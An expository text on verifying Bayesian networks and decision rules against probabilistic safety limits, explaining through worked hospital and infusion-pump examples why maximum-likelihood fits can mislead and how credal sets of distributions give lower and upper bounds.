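# Verifying Probabilistic Models When the Data Distribution Is Only Partly Known

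## What it means to verify a probabilistic model

A probabilistic model is a mathematical description of a situation that gives a probability to every possible outcome. People use such models to estimate how often something will go wrong, such as how often a screening rule will miss a disease or a lending rule will turn down a sound applicant. Verifying the model against a safety claim means showing by calculation that the bad event's probability under the model is no higher than a stated limit. The idea comes from model checking, a branch of computer science in which an algorithm checks every behaviour that a program or circuit design allows, looking for a forbidden one.

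We can read the text of a program, but the numbers in a probabilistic model stand for frequencies in the world, and someone has to supply them, usually from limited data. Any errors in those numbers carry over into the result, even if every step of the calculation is exact.

### Bayesian networks

Much of the work on this problem uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each point stands for a variable. An arrow from A to B makes A a parent of B, so the probabilities of B may depend on the value of A. Every variable has a table that lists its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Each entry in the table is a parameter, written θ.

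The tables together fix the probability of every complete outcome. To find the probability that the variables V₁ to Vₙ take the values v₁ to vₙ, one picks the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = θ(v₁ | u₁) × θ(v₂ | u₂) × … × θ(vₙ | uₙ)

Here uᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents in the outcome. An event such as "the patient goes untreated" usually covers many complete outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the products for those outcomes.

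A Bayesian network over twenty yes/no variables, each with at most three parents, needs no more than 160 free parameters, while a table of all joint outcomes would have over a million entries. Computing a probability from the network can still involve a sum with a million terms, so a good inference algorithm has to avoid writing them all out.

### Adding the decision rule to the network

Most safety claims concern a system that acts on what it observes. A decision function is a fixed rule or classifier that maps observed variables to an action or a prediction. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, add this function to the model as a variable for the rule's output, with the observed variables as its parents. For each input, the variable's probability table assigns one to the output that the rule gives and zero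 to every other output. The table depends only on the rule's input-output behaviour, so a random forest can be added to the network in the same way as a handwritten checklist, provided its inputs and outputs are discrete.

After this step "the rule errs" is an event like any other. A false positive, for instance, is the event that the added variable equals 1 while the true value equals 0. A safety property is then a claim of the form

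P(bad event) ≤ limit.

"Safety" here means the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense, which is common in AI research. In formal methods, the word covers only conditions whose violation can be observed in a finite run of the system.

### The treatment example

*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) gives a small fictional example. Patients have one of three strains of a disease, s1, s2 or s3, which nobody can observe directly. Only s3 is severe. The hospital would like to reserve an expensive treatment for s3 patients, and denying it to one of them would be disastrous. Doctors see a test result R (positive or negative) and whether the patient has symptoms, V. The decision function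 gives treatment when R and V agree, that is, when a patient tests positive and has symptoms or tests negative and has none.

The network has arrows from the strain S to R and V, and from R and V to the treatment variable T. The rule looks odd without the tables.

| Strain | Probability of a positive test | Probability of symptoms | Probability that the rule gives treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.95 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.23 |
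| s2 | 0.05 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.23 |
| s3 (severe) | 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.50 |

The last column is calculated from the midpoints of the ranges. Carriers of s1 mostly test positive without symptoms, and carriers of s2 mostly have symptoms but test negative. Agreement between test and symptoms is therefore a weak sign of s3.

The bad event is an untreated patient with s3, or T = 0 and S = s3. To compute its probability one also needs the prevalence of s3. Wijk and colleagues allow any prevalence up to 0.1. For a single calculation, take it to be 0.05, which is an assumption for illustration and does not come from their paper. Two complete outcomes make up the bad event. An s3 patient tests positive without symptoms with probability 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.010, and tests negative with symptoms with probability 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015. The table for T contributes a factor of 1 to each. Together:

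0.05 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.025

One patient in forty (0.025) is a severe case whom the rule leaves untreated. Suppose the hospital is considering a strict limit of 0.04 on this proportion and a looser one of 0.06 (also illustrative). On this calculation, the rule meets both.

The 0.025 is the fraction of all patients who are severe cases and go untreated. Among s3 patients alone, the rule withholds treatment half of the time, because the test is no better than chance for them. The figure also excludes the roughly 22% of all patients who receive the treatment without needing it, because the bad event doesn't include them. Whoever writes the property decides which of these matters, and no verification method will detect a badly chosen event.

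### The calculation, the model and the world

The statement "the probability of an untreated severe case is at most 0.04" can be wrong in three ways, which people often confuse.

The calculation itself may be faulty. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) presents a language for querying Bayesian networks, for example about whether P(event) ≤ p, and algorithms that answer the queries. Its correctness argument assumes that the standard inference routines it uses are correct. One of these routines uses random sampling, so it offers only statistical guarantees. These are weakest for rare events, which are often the ones of interest in safety work. The experiments used ten million samples per check, and an event with a probability of one in a hundred million would be absent from about nine such checks in ten.

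A calculation can be correct and still show that the property fails in the model. If the hospital enters a prevalence of 0.09 instead of 0.05, the same rule leaves 0.045 of all patients both severe and untreated. The network then fails the limit of 0.04 but meets the limit of 0.06.

Repeating the calculation cannot settle whether the property also holds for the patients who will actually arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues build this distinction between model and world into their definition of a safety guarantee, which has three components: a world model that describes what the system's actions lead to, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the system relative to the world model. In the treatment example, these are the network, the limit on the bad event and the inference algorithm. They anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex for any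 model to be accurate enough, and answer that every route to safety rests on some assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The reply is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and the verifier would issue the same certificate whether or not it was.

Field tests have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's long record of safe miles is no longer strong evidence of safety if other motorists begin to drive more aggressively around it. Sometimes the rule itself causes the change. Wang and colleagues describe an insurer that gives a discount to drivers who have taken a driving class. Before the discount, cautious people take the class. Afterwards, risk-seeking drivers also take it to get the discount, which weakens the link between the class and caution that the insurer's model relied on. Accurate predictions on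 past data do not protect against such changes. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, makes the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

### Verification with exact parameters

If we treat every parameter as exact, the difficulty of verification is mostly computational. In the worst case, computing an event's probability in a Bayesian network is #P-complete, which means it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Many practical networks are much easier. Nicoletti and colleagues ran their tool on networks of up to 1,041 variables. On the largest, a model for diagnosing neuromuscular disease, it computed the probability of a severe finding in under a second, but ran out of memory when they asked for the most probable complete explanation of that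 finding. The tool also answers what-if questions. The user changes one table entry, the tool rescales the other entries in that row so that the row sums to one, and the check runs again on that one alternative set of numbers.

Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, instead verify the classifier derived from a network. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) defines this classifier as a function that outputs 1 when the probability of the class, given the observed features, reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Stepka and colleagues compile this function into a decision diagram and translate the diagram into a Boolean formula. They then run a SAT solver on the formula, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

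The if-then query checks that every input within stated ranges receives a stated class. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input within those ranges that receives a different class. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds, and if it finds one, the user can examine it. The monotonicity query fixes some features and increases another. It checks that the predicted class changes at most once by searching for three increasing values of that feature whose predictions are high, low, high or low, high, low.

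Compilation is the slow step, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind, in which each feature depends on the class alone. Compiling the largest network that Stepka and colleagues tried, which had 76 variables, took about 280 seconds. Each network has to be compiled only once, and the queries afterwards took a few seconds at most.

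They also ran a study on credit decisions. They trained ten networks on a data set of 10,000 applicants and checked each against 11 expert rules, all of the form "an applicant with these features must receive a positive rating". One network, BN4, obeyed the most rules, seven, and had an accuracy of 72.3% on unseen data. Five networks obeyed none, yet one of them had an accuracy of 72.4%, so accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a network obeyed the rules. BN4 then failed a monotonicity query about an applicant with high net worth, no debt and an excellent payment history. Its predicted rating flipped more than once as the applicant's assets rose. Several networks that had broken every expert rule passed that query.

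An if-then result of this kind covers all inputs in its range, so it stays true for any population of applicants as long as the bank leaves the network unchanged. For the same reason, it gives no information about how often anything happens. A counterexample may describe an applicant who will never exist, and a network that obeys every rule may still approve many people who default. Similarly, the treatment rule always satisfies the statement "if the test is positive and the patient has symptoms, give treatment", at any prevalence, but half of the severe patients still go untreated.

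Stepka and colleagues also built all ten networks from a single data set. They learned each network's structure from a random tenth of the training data and chose the fitting method at random. The resulting networks obeyed between zero and seven rules. Each result was exact but applied only to one fitted network, and how much error the fitted parameters can introduce is a separate problem.

### Chance and ignorance

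The treatment network contains two sorts of uncertainty, and the calculation of 0.025 treats them alike. For a patient with s3, the test comes out positive half of the time. Wijk and colleagues assume that the hospital understands the test very well, so the 0.5 is exact and only chance remains. The 0.6 for symptoms is not exact, because the hospital has seen too few cases to pin down the true rate at which s3 causes symptoms more closely than between 0.4 and 0.8. It therefore does not know which distribution holds. Researchers call chance aleatoric uncertainty and this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a gambler who must choose among several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works.

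Averaging over the possible data distributions treats ignorance as chance, which can hide a violation of the limit. Suppose the prevalence of s3 is either 0.01 or 0.09, depending on the region, and the hospital considers the two equally likely for a new clinic. The average prevalence is 0.05, and the network returns 0.025, as before. But at any actual clinic, the probability of the bad event is either 0.005 or 0.045, and 0.045 is above the strict limit. The average is useful to someone who will open clinics in many regions and cares about the total, but it does not show that a given clinic meets the limit.

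The averaging also needed a probability for each region. Dalrymple and colleagues say a world model should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where such probabilities are available, and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no good basis for them.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data reduces ignorance depends on where the data come from. This qualifies the common answer that ignorance, unlike chance, goes away with more data. In his simplest construction, all the data come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden bit decides every outcome in a second region but has no influence in the first, so a single observation from the second region reveals the bit completely, while any number from the first reveals nothing about it. If there is noise, it takes several observations from the second region, but the uncertainty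 still shrinks fast. If a small share of the records comes from the second region, the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. At one record in a thousand, a few hundred records are almost useless. A hospital with excellent data from a city where s3 is rare is in much the same position when it opens a clinic elsewhere.

The line between chance and ignorance is partly the modeller's choice. The test's 0.5 might depend on how long the sample stood before analysis, and adding a variable for that delay to the network would turn some of the chance into something a doctor could find out. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model. It also adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right variables at all. For example, there might be a fourth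 strain, which no range around the existing parameters would cover. For large learned models, *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, concludes that one cannot split total uncertainty exactly into chance and ignorance. In a Bayesian network, the modeller can at least declare the split for each parameter, as Wijk and colleagues do when they give the test exact values and the symptoms a range.

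Once the split is explicit, we can strengthen the safety property by requiring it to hold for every input distribution in a given set. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) states this stronger property for neural networks. In one of its motivating examples, the engineers of a self-driving car have a model of how pedestrians move but do not know its exact parameters, and they want the probability of a collision to be small whichever values are right. For the hospital, the corresponding claim is that the probability of an untreated severe case stays within the limit at every prevalence up to 0.1 and every symptom rate in the table's ranges. Such a set of distributions, usually closed and convex, is called a credal set. The figure of 0.025 applies to only one distribution in the set.

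## Why a maximum-likelihood fit is not enough

People who settle on a single distribution usually choose it by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the recorded data most probable.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose the data consist of N independent cases, each recording the value of every variable. The network gives each case a probability that is a product of table entries, so the probability of the whole data set is a longer product of the same kind. Taking logarithms and collecting equal terms gives

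log-likelihood = Σ n(v, u) × log θ(v | u)

where the sum runs over all table entries and n(v, u) counts the cases in which a variable has the value v and its parents have the values u.

No entry in one row restricts an entry in another, so we can maximise each row separately. *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models* describes the same split at the level of variables: this 2023 work notes that complete data reduce learning to one local problem per variable. Take a row for a yes/no variable with m cases, of which k are "yes". Its contribution is k log θ + (m − k) log(1 − θ). The derivative, k/θ − (m − k)/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = k/m. Rows with more than two values work the same way, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is

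θ(v | u) = n(v, u) / n(u)

which is the observed frequency in that row. If 50 recorded patients have strain s3 and 30 of them have symptoms, the estimated symptom rate for s3 is 0.6.

In the treatment example nobody observes the strain, so these counts would not exist. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) describes a common workaround, the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It computes the expected counts under the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters from those counts, and repeats. It may stop at a local maximum rather than the best fit. Fitting is therefore easier with complete data, but the objections to maximum likelihood arise even then.

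### The case for maximum likelihood

When the model family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, maximum likelihood is very hard to improve on. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) cite the classical result of Cramér and Rao that no consistent estimator (one that converges to the truth) has a lower mean squared error in the limit of large samples.

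The advantage carries over to decisions. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of choosing a decision from data. The first fits a model by maximum likelihood and optimises against it. The second picks the model parameters whose resulting decision has the lowest average loss on the data. The third minimises the average loss on the data without a model. The paper measures regret, the extra loss from the chosen decision compared with the best possible one. With a correct model family and enough data, maximum likelihood is the least likely of the three to exceed any given level of regret, but the order reverses when the family is wrong.

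This is a strong argument for maximum likelihood as a general-purpose method, but it holds only if the model family is correct, the sample is large, and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Regret is also an average over all outcomes, whereas a safety property concerns one event, which is often rare.

### Sampling error and zero counts

Suppose an infusion pump develops a fault in 2% of uses, and its alarm stays silent in 0.5% of those faults (the figures are invented for illustration). The probability of an undetected fault is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 uses. The safety property allows at most one in 20,000, so the pump's rate is twice the limit.

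An analyst who doesn't know the alarm's failure rate has records of 15,000 uses, about 300 of them with a fault. If the true failure rate is 0.005, the probability that the alarm worked in all 300 is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The estimated failure rate would then be 0/300 = 0, and the fitted probability of an undetected fault would be 0.02 × 0 = 0, so the fitted network would satisfy any upper limit on that probability. About 56% of such samples contain at most one silent alarm, which puts the estimate below the true rate.

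Only 300 of the 15,000 records were relevant to the alarm, and rows with several parents can have far fewer. If a row applies only when three independent conditions hold, each present in 5% of cases, it covers one case in 8,000. A data set of 100,000 records then contains about twelve such cases. If the bad outcome has a probability of 5% in that row, it is more likely than not to be absent from all twelve. For a combination that never occurs in the data, the formula gives 0/0, so there is no estimate. Wijk and colleagues mention rare parent values as a reason to let the amount of uncertainty differ from row to row.

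The same problem affects models of systems that move between states over time. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that any method that estimates transition probabilities from samples risks getting them wrong. If a transition's probability is estimated as zero, the model leaves that transition out, and a dangerous state it leads to may look unreachable.

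In *Likelihood-Based Robust Classification with Bayesian Networks*, Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani used seven data sets to measure a practical effect of scarce data. They looked for cases that other networks, with a likelihood of at least 15% of the maximum, would classify differently. An ordinary network with a single set of fitted parameters was clearly less accurate on those cases, and someone using only that network would not have known which cases they were.

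One remedy is to report a standard error, which for a frequency θ estimated from m cases is √(θ(1 − θ)/m). For a symptom rate of 0.6 from 50 patients, the standard error is about 0.07, which is a useful warning. For the alarm with no recorded failures, it is zero, so the formula indicates complete certainty where it is least justified. Properly built confidence limits avoid this problem, but they replace the point estimate with a range.

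Smoothing is another reply. It adds s imaginary cases to a row, divided among the possible values in fixed shares t:

θ(v | u) = (n(v, u) + s·t) / (n(u) + s)

Antonucci and colleagues note that setting s, the number of imaginary observations, to 0 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. If we add two imaginary faults, one of which the alarm misses, the alarm's estimated failure rate after 300 successful results is 1/302, or 0.33%. The fitted probability of an undetected fault is then about 0.000066, which exceeds the limit of 0.00005, so the pump rightly fails. If we add only one imaginary fault, counted as half detected and half missed, the estimated failure rate is 0.5/301, the fitted probability is about 0.000033, and the pump passes. Smoothing avoids an estimate of zero, but when the real data contain no failures, the verdict can depend on how many imaginary ones the analyst adds.

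### Rare events and the log-likelihood

Even a very large sample leaves a problem with the objective itself. Log-likelihood adds up the cases, so an outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a model gives the undetected fault a probability of q = 10⁻⁹ when the true probability is p = 10⁻⁴. The expected loss in log-likelihood per use is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
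= 10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁵) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/(1 − 10⁻⁹))
≈ 0.00115 − 0.00010 = 0.00105 nats

A nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural. For comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 52.3% probability of heads loses about the same amount per toss. The fault's estimated probability is off by a factor of 100,000, yet a fitting procedure would penalize the two errors nearly equally.

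Maximizing likelihood can improve the fit to common events at the expense of rare ones when parameters are shared, when a formula with few parameters replaces a probability table, or when someone uses log-likelihood to choose between models. This trade-off does not arise when fitting a Bayesian network with unrestricted tables. Each row has its own parameters, so fitting common events better does not worsen the fit to rare ones, and every estimate converges to the true frequency.

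Log-likelihood is sensitive to rare events once they happen. If an undetected fault occurs in a test set of 10,000 uses, that single case lowers the wrong model's log-likelihood by 11.5 nats relative to the right one's. But there is a 37% probability that the test set contains no such fault, and then the wrong model scores about one nat better. Good held-out log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence about an event that the test data may not contain.

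Replacing log-likelihood with another proper scoring rule does not remove the difficulty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, as they do with log-likelihood. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by their tail behaviour, meaning the way probabilities fall off towards extreme values. The proof concerns extremes of a numerical outcome rather than a single table entry. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even where suitable scores exist, evaluating rare events can take large samples, which is closer to the pump's case.

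### A wrong model family

A model family is misspecified if no choice of parameters gives the true distribution. The estimate still converges as data accumulate, but to a substitute. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, define this limit as the parameters with the highest expected log-likelihood under the true distribution P. Equivalently, it is the member Q of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P,

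KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

which is the expected loss calculated above for the pump. White (1982) worked out how the estimate varies around this limit in large samples.

The closest member may be far off on the bad event. The treatment network has no arrow between the test result and the symptoms, so it assumes that the two are independent among patients with the same strain. Suppose that in reality they are linked among s3 patients as follows (the figures are again invented):

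| s3 patients | Symptoms | No symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 12% | 38% |
| Negative test | 48% | 2% |

Half of these patients test positive and 60% have symptoms, as in the original tables, so with unlimited data maximum likelihood returns the original entries of 0.5 and 0.6. At a prevalence of 0.05, the network again gives a probability of 0.025 for an untreated severe case. But the rule withholds treatment whenever test and symptoms disagree, which now happens for 38% + 48% = 86% of s3 patients. The true probability of an untreated severe case is therefore 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.043, above the strict limit of 0.04. The error comes from the missing arrow, since every estimated entry is correct, yet omitting the arrow lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.016 nats per patient.

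Changing the symptom rate would not reveal the problem. Because s3 patients are equally likely to test positive or negative, the network gives 0.025 at any symptom rate. Smoothing and standard errors do not help either, because they address the probabilities in the graph and take the graph itself as given.

Testing for the dependence and adding the arrow works if the records include all the relevant variables, but the symptom table then has twice as many rows, with fewer cases in each. A graph with every possible arrow can represent any distribution over its variables, but it needs a table as large as the one that Bayesian networks were meant to avoid.

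A more modest defence is that a slightly wrong model may be harmless. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) found that maximum likelihood can still be better at avoiding very large regrets when the family is nearly right, while fitting directly for the decision does better when the family is clearly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) identifies directions of misspecification that do not affect the decision. In the hospital, for example, a link between test and symptoms among s1 patients would leave the probability of an untreated s3 case unchanged. But to rely on this defence, an analyst must know the direction in which the model is wrong. Corrupted records can do similar damage even when the family is correct, because the estimate then converges to the best fit for a mixture of real and corrupted cases.

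### A different population

In the earlier example, the prevalence of s3 is 0.01 in the first region and 0.09 in the second. If the hospital has a million patient records from a city in the first region, its estimate for an untreated severe case is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.00005. A hundred times as many records from the city would reduce the standard error to 0.000005, but the estimate would still be 0.005, while the true figure in the second region is 0.045. The standard error measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples from the city.

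Ge and colleagues give the best defence of maximum likelihood here. They study covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probabilities of the output given the inputs stay the same. For a broad range of problems where the model family contains the true conditional distribution, they prove that no method that learns from the old data can guarantee a prediction error in the new setting more than a constant factor smaller than that of maximum likelihood on the old data alone.

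We can apply this to the symptom table, with the strain as the input and symptoms as the output. The main term in their error bound is then proportional to the sum, over the three strains, of new prevalence divided by old prevalence. Without a shift, the sum is 3. If s3 rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and s1 and s2 share the remainder equally in both places, the sum is about 10.8. The bound is 3.6 times as large because the city data include few s3 patients, but it still shrinks as records accumulate.

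So more city records improve the symptom table but not the estimate of the new prevalence, and the safety property depends on both. Someone must also justify the assumption that s3 causes symptoms at the same rate in both places. If the model family is also wrong, maximum likelihood is no longer optimal. In some worst cases the best method is a weighted version of maximum likelihood, which gives old records more weight when their inputs are more common in the new setting. This method requires knowing the new distribution of inputs.

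### Choosing the decision that looks safest

So far we have assumed that the decision was fixed before anyone looked at the estimates. In practice, people often use the fitted model to choose the decision too, which favours options whose risk the model underestimates.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer tests ten alarm designs, each on 300 faults, and all ten have the same true failure rate of 0.5%. Each design has a 22% chance of having no failures in its test, and the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. The manufacturer picks a design with no failures and reports an estimated failure rate of zero.

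*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general effect from Jensen's inequality. By this inequality, the expected value of the lowest estimate is at most the lowest of the expected values, so on average the chosen option's estimated cost is no higher than its true cost, and is usually lower. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. The optimism typically shrinks as the sample grows, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) shows that the probability of being too optimistic does not go to zero.

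Testing the chosen alarm on 300 new faults would fix the manufacturer's problem. But often nobody can observe what the new decision would have done, so analysts fit a second model to a separate part of the data and use it to evaluate the decision. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this method can fail badly, even with unlimited data.

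In their simplest example, a treatment level t lies between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If t₀ = 0.99 and the maximum benefit is 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.0033. The line predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at t = 1, where the true benefit is zero. A second fit on other data gives the same line, so splitting the data does not correct the error.

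They also construct an example in which the family is correct and false optimism comes from regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero to prevent overfitting. The pull is strongest where data are scarce, and an optimiser can exploit the resulting bias. Smoothing, which is used to remedy zero counts, is a form of regularisation, so it can also contribute to false optimism.

Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, and built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% that earlier studies had claimed for real programmes. The method would therefore have shown large gains whether or not the real programmes produced any. Bastani and colleagues also surveyed 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model,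 optimised a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, including 35 that evaluated the decision with the same model that had produced it.

If past decisions were random with known probabilities, one can instead evaluate the new rule by reweighting the outcomes of past cases in which the old decision matched it. This estimate is unbiased and does not depend on a correct model, provided that the evaluation data are separate from the data used to choose the rule. It can be very noisy when there are many possible decisions, and more so when the bad event is rare.

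### Averaging over a posterior

A Bayesian would object to choosing a single best-fitting network, and would instead start with a prior distribution over the parameters, update it on the data, and average predictions over the posterior. Heckerman shows that if the data are complete and the prior treats the parameters of different rows as independent, they remain independent after the update. The probability of a complete outcome is a product of one entry from each table, so its average is the product of those entries' averages. Each entry's average is the smoothed frequency given earlier, with the prior supplying the imaginary cases.

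Averaging over infinitely many networks therefore gives every outcome the same probability as one ordinary network with smoothed tables. This handles zero counts sensibly, and with a well-chosen prior it is a good way to predict the next case. As the sample grows, the prior matters less and the result approaches the maximum-likelihood fit. The posterior covers only networks with the given graph, so averaging cannot add a missing arrow, and it describes only the population that supplied the data. Heckerman also describes averaging over several graphs, which eases the first limitation but still gives one probability for each event.

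Like the average over two regions, the posterior average can hide a violation of the limit. In the pump example, the alarm sounded for all 300 faults, and the prior carries the weight of one imaginary fault. The posterior average probability of an undetected fault is 0.000033, within the limit of 0.00005. But under the same posterior, still treating the 2% fault rate as exact, the probability that the true figure exceeds the limit is more than one in five. The full posterior can support bounds on harm, but if an analyst passes only its average to the verifier, the verifier will certify the pump.

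## Sets of distributions in place of one distribution

An analyst who doesn't want to certify the pump on an average can check the limit against every distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out. Together these distributions form a credal set, and imprecise probability is the branch of statistics and philosophy that works with such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution.

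### Lower and upper values

*Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) requires a credal set to be closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so the hospital's set contains a prevalence of exactly 0.1. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so if P and Q belong to it, wP + (1 − w)Q does too for any weight w between 0 and 1.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The distribution that makes an event most probable makes its opposite least probable, so

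upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A)

If f assigns a number, such as a cost, to each outcome x, its expectation under P is Σ P(x) × f(x). The lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest values of this sum over all P in the set. The probability of an event is the special case in which f is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

In the treatment example, Wijk and colleagues let the prevalence π of s3 range from 0 to 0.1 and the symptom rate v of s3 patients from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of an untreated severe case is

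π × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.5 × π

so its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 0.05.

### Why the extremes lie at the corners

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but finding the extremes rarely requires checking all of them. Suppose the hospital wants to bound the average cost of care, which is $1,000 for a patient with s1, $2,000 for one with s2 and $10,000 for one with s3. It knows that the prevalence of s3 is at most 0.1 and that the prevalence of s1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. All of these numbers are invented except the limit on s3.

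Draw an equilateral triangle of height 1 with one corner for each strain. Every point in it is a distribution, and the probability of a strain is the point's distance from the side opposite that strain's corner. The limit on s3 leaves a thin strip along the side that joins s1 and s2. The limits on s1 cut the strip with two parallel lines, which leaves a parallelogram with four corners:

| s1 | s2 | s3 | Average cost |
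|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Distributions with the same average cost lie on a straight line, and the lines for different costs are parallel. If we slide such a line across the parallelogram towards higher or lower costs, the last place it touches is either a corner or an entire edge, including its two corners. The lowest and highest average costs therefore both occur at corners, which gives a lower expectation of 1.4 and an upper expectation of 2.5.

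The algebra is the same for any finite number of outcomes. An extreme point is a member of the set that is not a mixture of two other members. Every member P is a mixture w₁P₁ + … + wₖPₖ of extreme points, with weights that sum to one. Its expectation is the same mixture of their expectations, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The argument fails for quantities that are not linear in the distribution. The variance of a yes/no variable is p(1 − p), so if p can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the variance is largest at p = 0.5, inside the interval.

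Requiring a set of distributions to be convex can add distributions that nobody intended to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two independent events that each have probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under another. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives a probability of 5/18 that both events occur, while independence would require 1/4. The added distributions do no harm for the safety properties considered here, because mixtures never extend the range of an expectation.

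### Intervals, constraints and contamination

The simplest way to specify a set of distributions is to give each outcome a lowest and a highest probability. Since probabilities sum to one, these intervals restrict each other. In the cost example, the limits on s1 and s3 already force s2 to lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

Linear constraints can express comparisons too. If doctors also know that s1 is at least as common as s2, the inequality P(s1) ≥ P(s2) cuts off part of the parallelogram. The upper expected cost falls from 2.5 to 2.35, which occurs at a new corner with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

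An ε-contamination set starts from a central distribution p and mixes it with any distribution q whatsoever:

r = (1 − ε) × p + ε × q

The modeller trusts p for a share 1 − ε of cases and claims to know nothing about the rest. Rocchi and colleagues define the same set by the inequality r(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × p(x) for every outcome x. In the triangle it is a small copy of the whole triangle, shrunk by the factor ε. For any event that is neither impossible nor certain,

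lower P(A) = (1 − ε) × p(A)
upper P(A) = (1 − ε) × p(A) + ε

With a central estimate of 0.025 for an untreated severe case and an ε of 0.01, the upper probability is about 0.035, which meets the strict limit. Rare events allow only a much smaller ε, because the upper probability is never below ε. The smoothed estimate for the pump was 0.000033 against a limit of 0.00005, so the upper probability stays within the limit only if ε is below about 0.000017.

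When ε equals 1, the central distribution has no effect and the set, called the vacuous set, contains every distribution. Every event that is neither impossible nor certain then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Analysts can also derive sets from counts, or by taking all distributions within a chosen distance of an estimate.

### A set has no weights

A Bayesian posterior also covers many distributions, but it weights them, so an analyst can average over them to get a single number. Averaging over a credal set requires additional information because the set has no weights.

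The result of adding equal weights depends on how one describes the unknown quantity. Suppose the alarm's failure rate lies between 0.0005 and 0.005. Equal weights on all rates in this range give an average of 0.00275. With faults in 2% of uses, the probability of an undetected fault is 0.000055, and the pump fails verification. Another engineer might describe the same alarm by the average number of faults per failure, which lies between 200 and 2,000. Equal weights on that number give an average failure rate of about 0.00128 and a probability of about 0.000026, and the pump passes. The credal set gives a range from 0.00001 to 0.0001 under both descriptions.

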